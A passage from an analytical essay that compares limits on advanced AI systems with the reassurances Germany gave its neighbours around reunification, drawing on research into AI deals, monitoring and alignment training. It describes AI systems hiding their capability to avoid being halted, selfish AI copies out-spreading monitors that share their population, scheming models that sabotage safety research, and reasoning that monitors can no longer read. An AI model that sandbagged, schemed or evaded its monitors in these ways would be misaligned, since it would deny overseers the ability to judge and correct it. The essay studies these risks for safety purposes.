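People also need to know when to halt an AI system. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI benefits from appearing weak, even if it has good intentions. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 to it and tests would expose the deception 30 per cent of the time. It is then better off hiding its capability whenever the disadvantages of hiding total less than 70. In the model, this holds as long as highly capable systems are fairly rare, and in that case hiding does not prove bad intentions. Mohseni advises against basing the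 decision to halt on capability alone. Germany's neighbours could judge its military strength more easily, because they could count its tanks and inspect its barracks.

Mohseni also considers competition among many versions of an AI. If versions that keep more resources spread faster, a version that leaves people nothing will displace one that leaves them a quarter unless the expected penalty is at least a quarter. If monitors catch selfish versions half the time and take 60 per cent of their resources, the expected penalty is 30 per cent, which is enough. If monitors catch only 40 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 24 per cent and the selfish versions spread. When the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as selfish versions multiply. Even with the 50 per cent detection rate as a starting point, selfish versions then take over once they exceed a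 sixth of the total. The euro's deficit rules had a similar weakness, since the ministers who voted on penalties might need leniency themselves.

A group also has leverage only if the AI cannot replace it. If several groups can supply the same chips or labour, competition drives each group's reward down to what it would get without an agreement. The few who control a scarce input may prosper long after everyone else has fallen behind. In 1990 Bonn needed a signature from each of the Four Powers, while Italy had misgivings but could not withhold anything Bonn needed.

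Mohseni assumes but does not prove that an AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable. Germany's experience in monetary affairs was the opposite, because leaving the euro area became more expensive even as Germany gained influence within it. An institution can therefore make a growing power need its partners more. This is the best reason to doubt that leverage over such a power must disappear, but it may not carry over to AI. Germany could not replace its neighbours, whereas an AI that could do all human work and run its own chip supply would have replaced the people it once needed. Mohseni compares people in that position to American horses and mules, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

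An AI that does not need people might also leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that people would then keep what they had, but only if the AI does not want the resources they use.

### The danger of binding promises

The ability to make binding promises solves a problem in Mohseni's model, but Hammond and colleagues point out that it also makes threats more effective. Ransomware attackers, who lock a victim's files, would collect more ransoms if they could prove that they would restore the files after payment. An attacker could also extort people more effectively if they could bind an AI-controlled weapon to fire unless their demands were met.

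Binding promises are also dangerous when they rest on a mistake. Hammond and colleagues describe the Soviet Union's automated Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It could deter an attack because it was hard to stop, but that would also have made a false alarm more dangerous. They note that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives governments and companies a reason to hand decisions to AI. They recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions and designing AI systems that can renegotiate when circumstances change. They also suggest relying more on reputation, for example by giving each AI agent a unique identifier so others can look up its record.

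Limits that last have a drawback. Monetary union reassured France because no German government could easily undo it, but for the same reason Germany was stuck with an interest rate that did not suit its economy during its slump in the early 2000s. The 1954 limits on West German ships and missiles were more flexible, because West Germany's allies could relax them at its request. A limit on an AI system could work the same way, with people deciding when to relax it. The system would not need to be able to bind itself, so the limit would not make its threats more credible.

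### Proposals to make deals with AI systems

Several researchers want to bargain with AI systems before the systems become too powerful. *Making deals with early schemers*, a June 2025 proposal from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, is about systems that secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The company that built such a system would offer to pay it to prove that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research or report security holes. The money would go to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. They would invest most of it until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept to the deal.

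Redwood Research concentrates on early AI systems, those with at most a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. A system that could seize power would probably ignore an offer of an agreement. An early system can expect to be replaced by a more capable successor, perhaps with different goals, so it may prefer to help people restrain that successor. Kohl had a similar reason to make monetary union irreversible, because he doubted that later chancellors would complete it.

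In these deals, people also make a promise that is hard to trust. An AI system cannot own property or sue, and its developers control much of what it learns about the world. It would even learn about the agreement from them, since Redwood Research suggests training the system on documents about the deal. The foundation tries to solve this by letting the system rely on trustees with a legal duty instead of on the company. Moscow had reason to want something similar in 1990, when it got the troop ceiling in writing but only spoken assurances about NATO's expansion.

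*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats the chance of a deal as the product of what each side gains and how far each side trusts the other, so a deal is ruled out if any of these is zero. If an AI wants at least 30 units of value for its help but sees only a 20 per cent chance that people will deliver, they would have to offer 150, which may be more than the help is worth. The time for a deal may also be short, because people do not need one while they fully control the system and may be unable to offer enough once it is strong. A company also cannot promise the resources of future generations.

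The taxonomy therefore favours deals that both sides can complete quickly and check, such as evidence of misalignment in return for an irreversible payment. Moscow could similarly see Bonn's credits and its housing for returning Soviet soldiers arrive. A promise never to seize power is much harder to secure because nobody can soon check it. The easiest deals to make are thus a poor substitute for the lasting limits people would most want.

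At least one trial has used real money. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic with an older model, Claude 3 Opus. They tested whether it would stop lying to them if they gave it a way to object to tasks, in some cases together with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It accepted such offers more than 75 per cent of the time, and they paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objections to Fish, so the experiment is weak evidence that payment gives people leverage. Payment may even backfire, because a system that expects a reward for evidence of its past scheming has a reason to scheme and keep the proof.

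*Risk-Averse AIs*, from the research group Forethought, proposes training AIs to dislike risk, so that a modest payment would be enough to stop them from rebelling. Suppose a system can have 10 for certain or a one-in-five chance of 100. The gamble is worth 20 on average, but a sufficiently cautious system would take the 10. Under this proposal, developers would shape an AI's attitude to risk before negotiating with it, which France and the Soviet Union could not do with Kohl.

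### Where the comparison breaks down

Much of what reassured Germany's neighbours has no equivalent in an AI system. Kohl needed a majority in parliament and faced elections, and citizens could challenge the Maastricht Treaty in court. Foreign governments could follow these disputes in the newspapers, and Ikenberry counts such openness among the reasons to believe a democracy's promises. American, British and French troops stayed on German soil. Above all, Germany was much weaker than its neighbours combined, even after reunification. People cannot count on remaining stronger than an AI whose capability keeps growing.

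With an AI system, it is also less clear who is making the promise. In 1990 it was clear that the united Germany would take on the duties in the Two-plus-Four Treaty. But a company may run thousands of copies of one model at once, and Transformer notes that a deal with one copy might not bind the others.

Reading what an AI system writes while it works through a problem has been the substitute for reading German newspapers. Lindsey, whose interpretability team at Anthropic studies what happens inside AI models, expects this method to become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's recent models, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

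In one respect, people can learn more about an AI system than anyone could about Germany. Hammond and colleagues observe that people can run the same code many times on different inputs. Nobody can rerun December 1989 without Mitterrand's demand to find out whether Kohl would still have agreed to a date. Developers can offer a system the same limit with and without a reward, though the results are less useful if the system recognises the test.

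The most important difference is that people can shape an AI system's aims before they ask it to accept anything. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour the company wants from its general-purpose models. They want Claude to put human oversight ahead of its other ethical principles during the current period of AI development, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. Their reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could turn out to have harmful values that people need to find and correct. They explain this because they want Claude to understand the limits and "ideally agree with the reasoning behind them".

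If a Claude model accepts this limit, its acceptance is neither extracted nor freely chosen. Anthropic did not have to overcome the model's refusal by withholding something it wanted, but Anthropic wanted the limit and trained the model to accept it. The limit may be only a small burden to the model, but only because that training worked.

West Germany's nuclear pledge is the nearest German parallel. The Western powers first required a version of it in 1954, and by 1989 hardly anyone in Bonn wanted the weapons it ruled out. Outside pressure probably helped form the attitudes that made the 1990 pledge so easy to make. But those attitudes took 35 years to form, and the Western powers had to leave Germans free to argue about the pledge.

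Anthropic trains all its general-purpose models to accept oversight, so a model's acceptance is weak evidence of good intentions, as is a state's acceptance under heavy pressure. Training could still achieve more than any bargain if it changes what a system aims at, because that would raise α, the one quantity in Mohseni's model that protects people once they have lost their leverage. But it may only change how the system behaves in situations like those used in training.

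The evidence on this is mostly discouraging. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In January 2026, Askell and colleagues wrote that training on even quite narrow behaviours often has broad effects on how a model understands itself. Both can be true, since the effects that spread may not be the intended ones. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that a model behaved much the same in realistic tests whether it was trained on documents about well-behaved AI or misbehaving AI.

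Training can also make a good test result weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research, reports that training a model on scenarios similar to a test reduces its misbehaviour in that test but not in separate audits. It also reports that teaching models the reasons for good behaviour carries over better, which supports Anthropic's decision to explain the limits it sets for its models.

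Until researchers know how far such training carries over to unfamiliar situations, a system's compliance with a limit in familiar ones is weak evidence that it will comply elsewhere, much like Germany's compliance with its troop ceiling while the Bundeswehr was far below it. Better evidence would come from unfamiliar situations where the limit makes a task harder and nothing suggests a test. People need to collect that evidence while they can still take back the autonomy they have granted.
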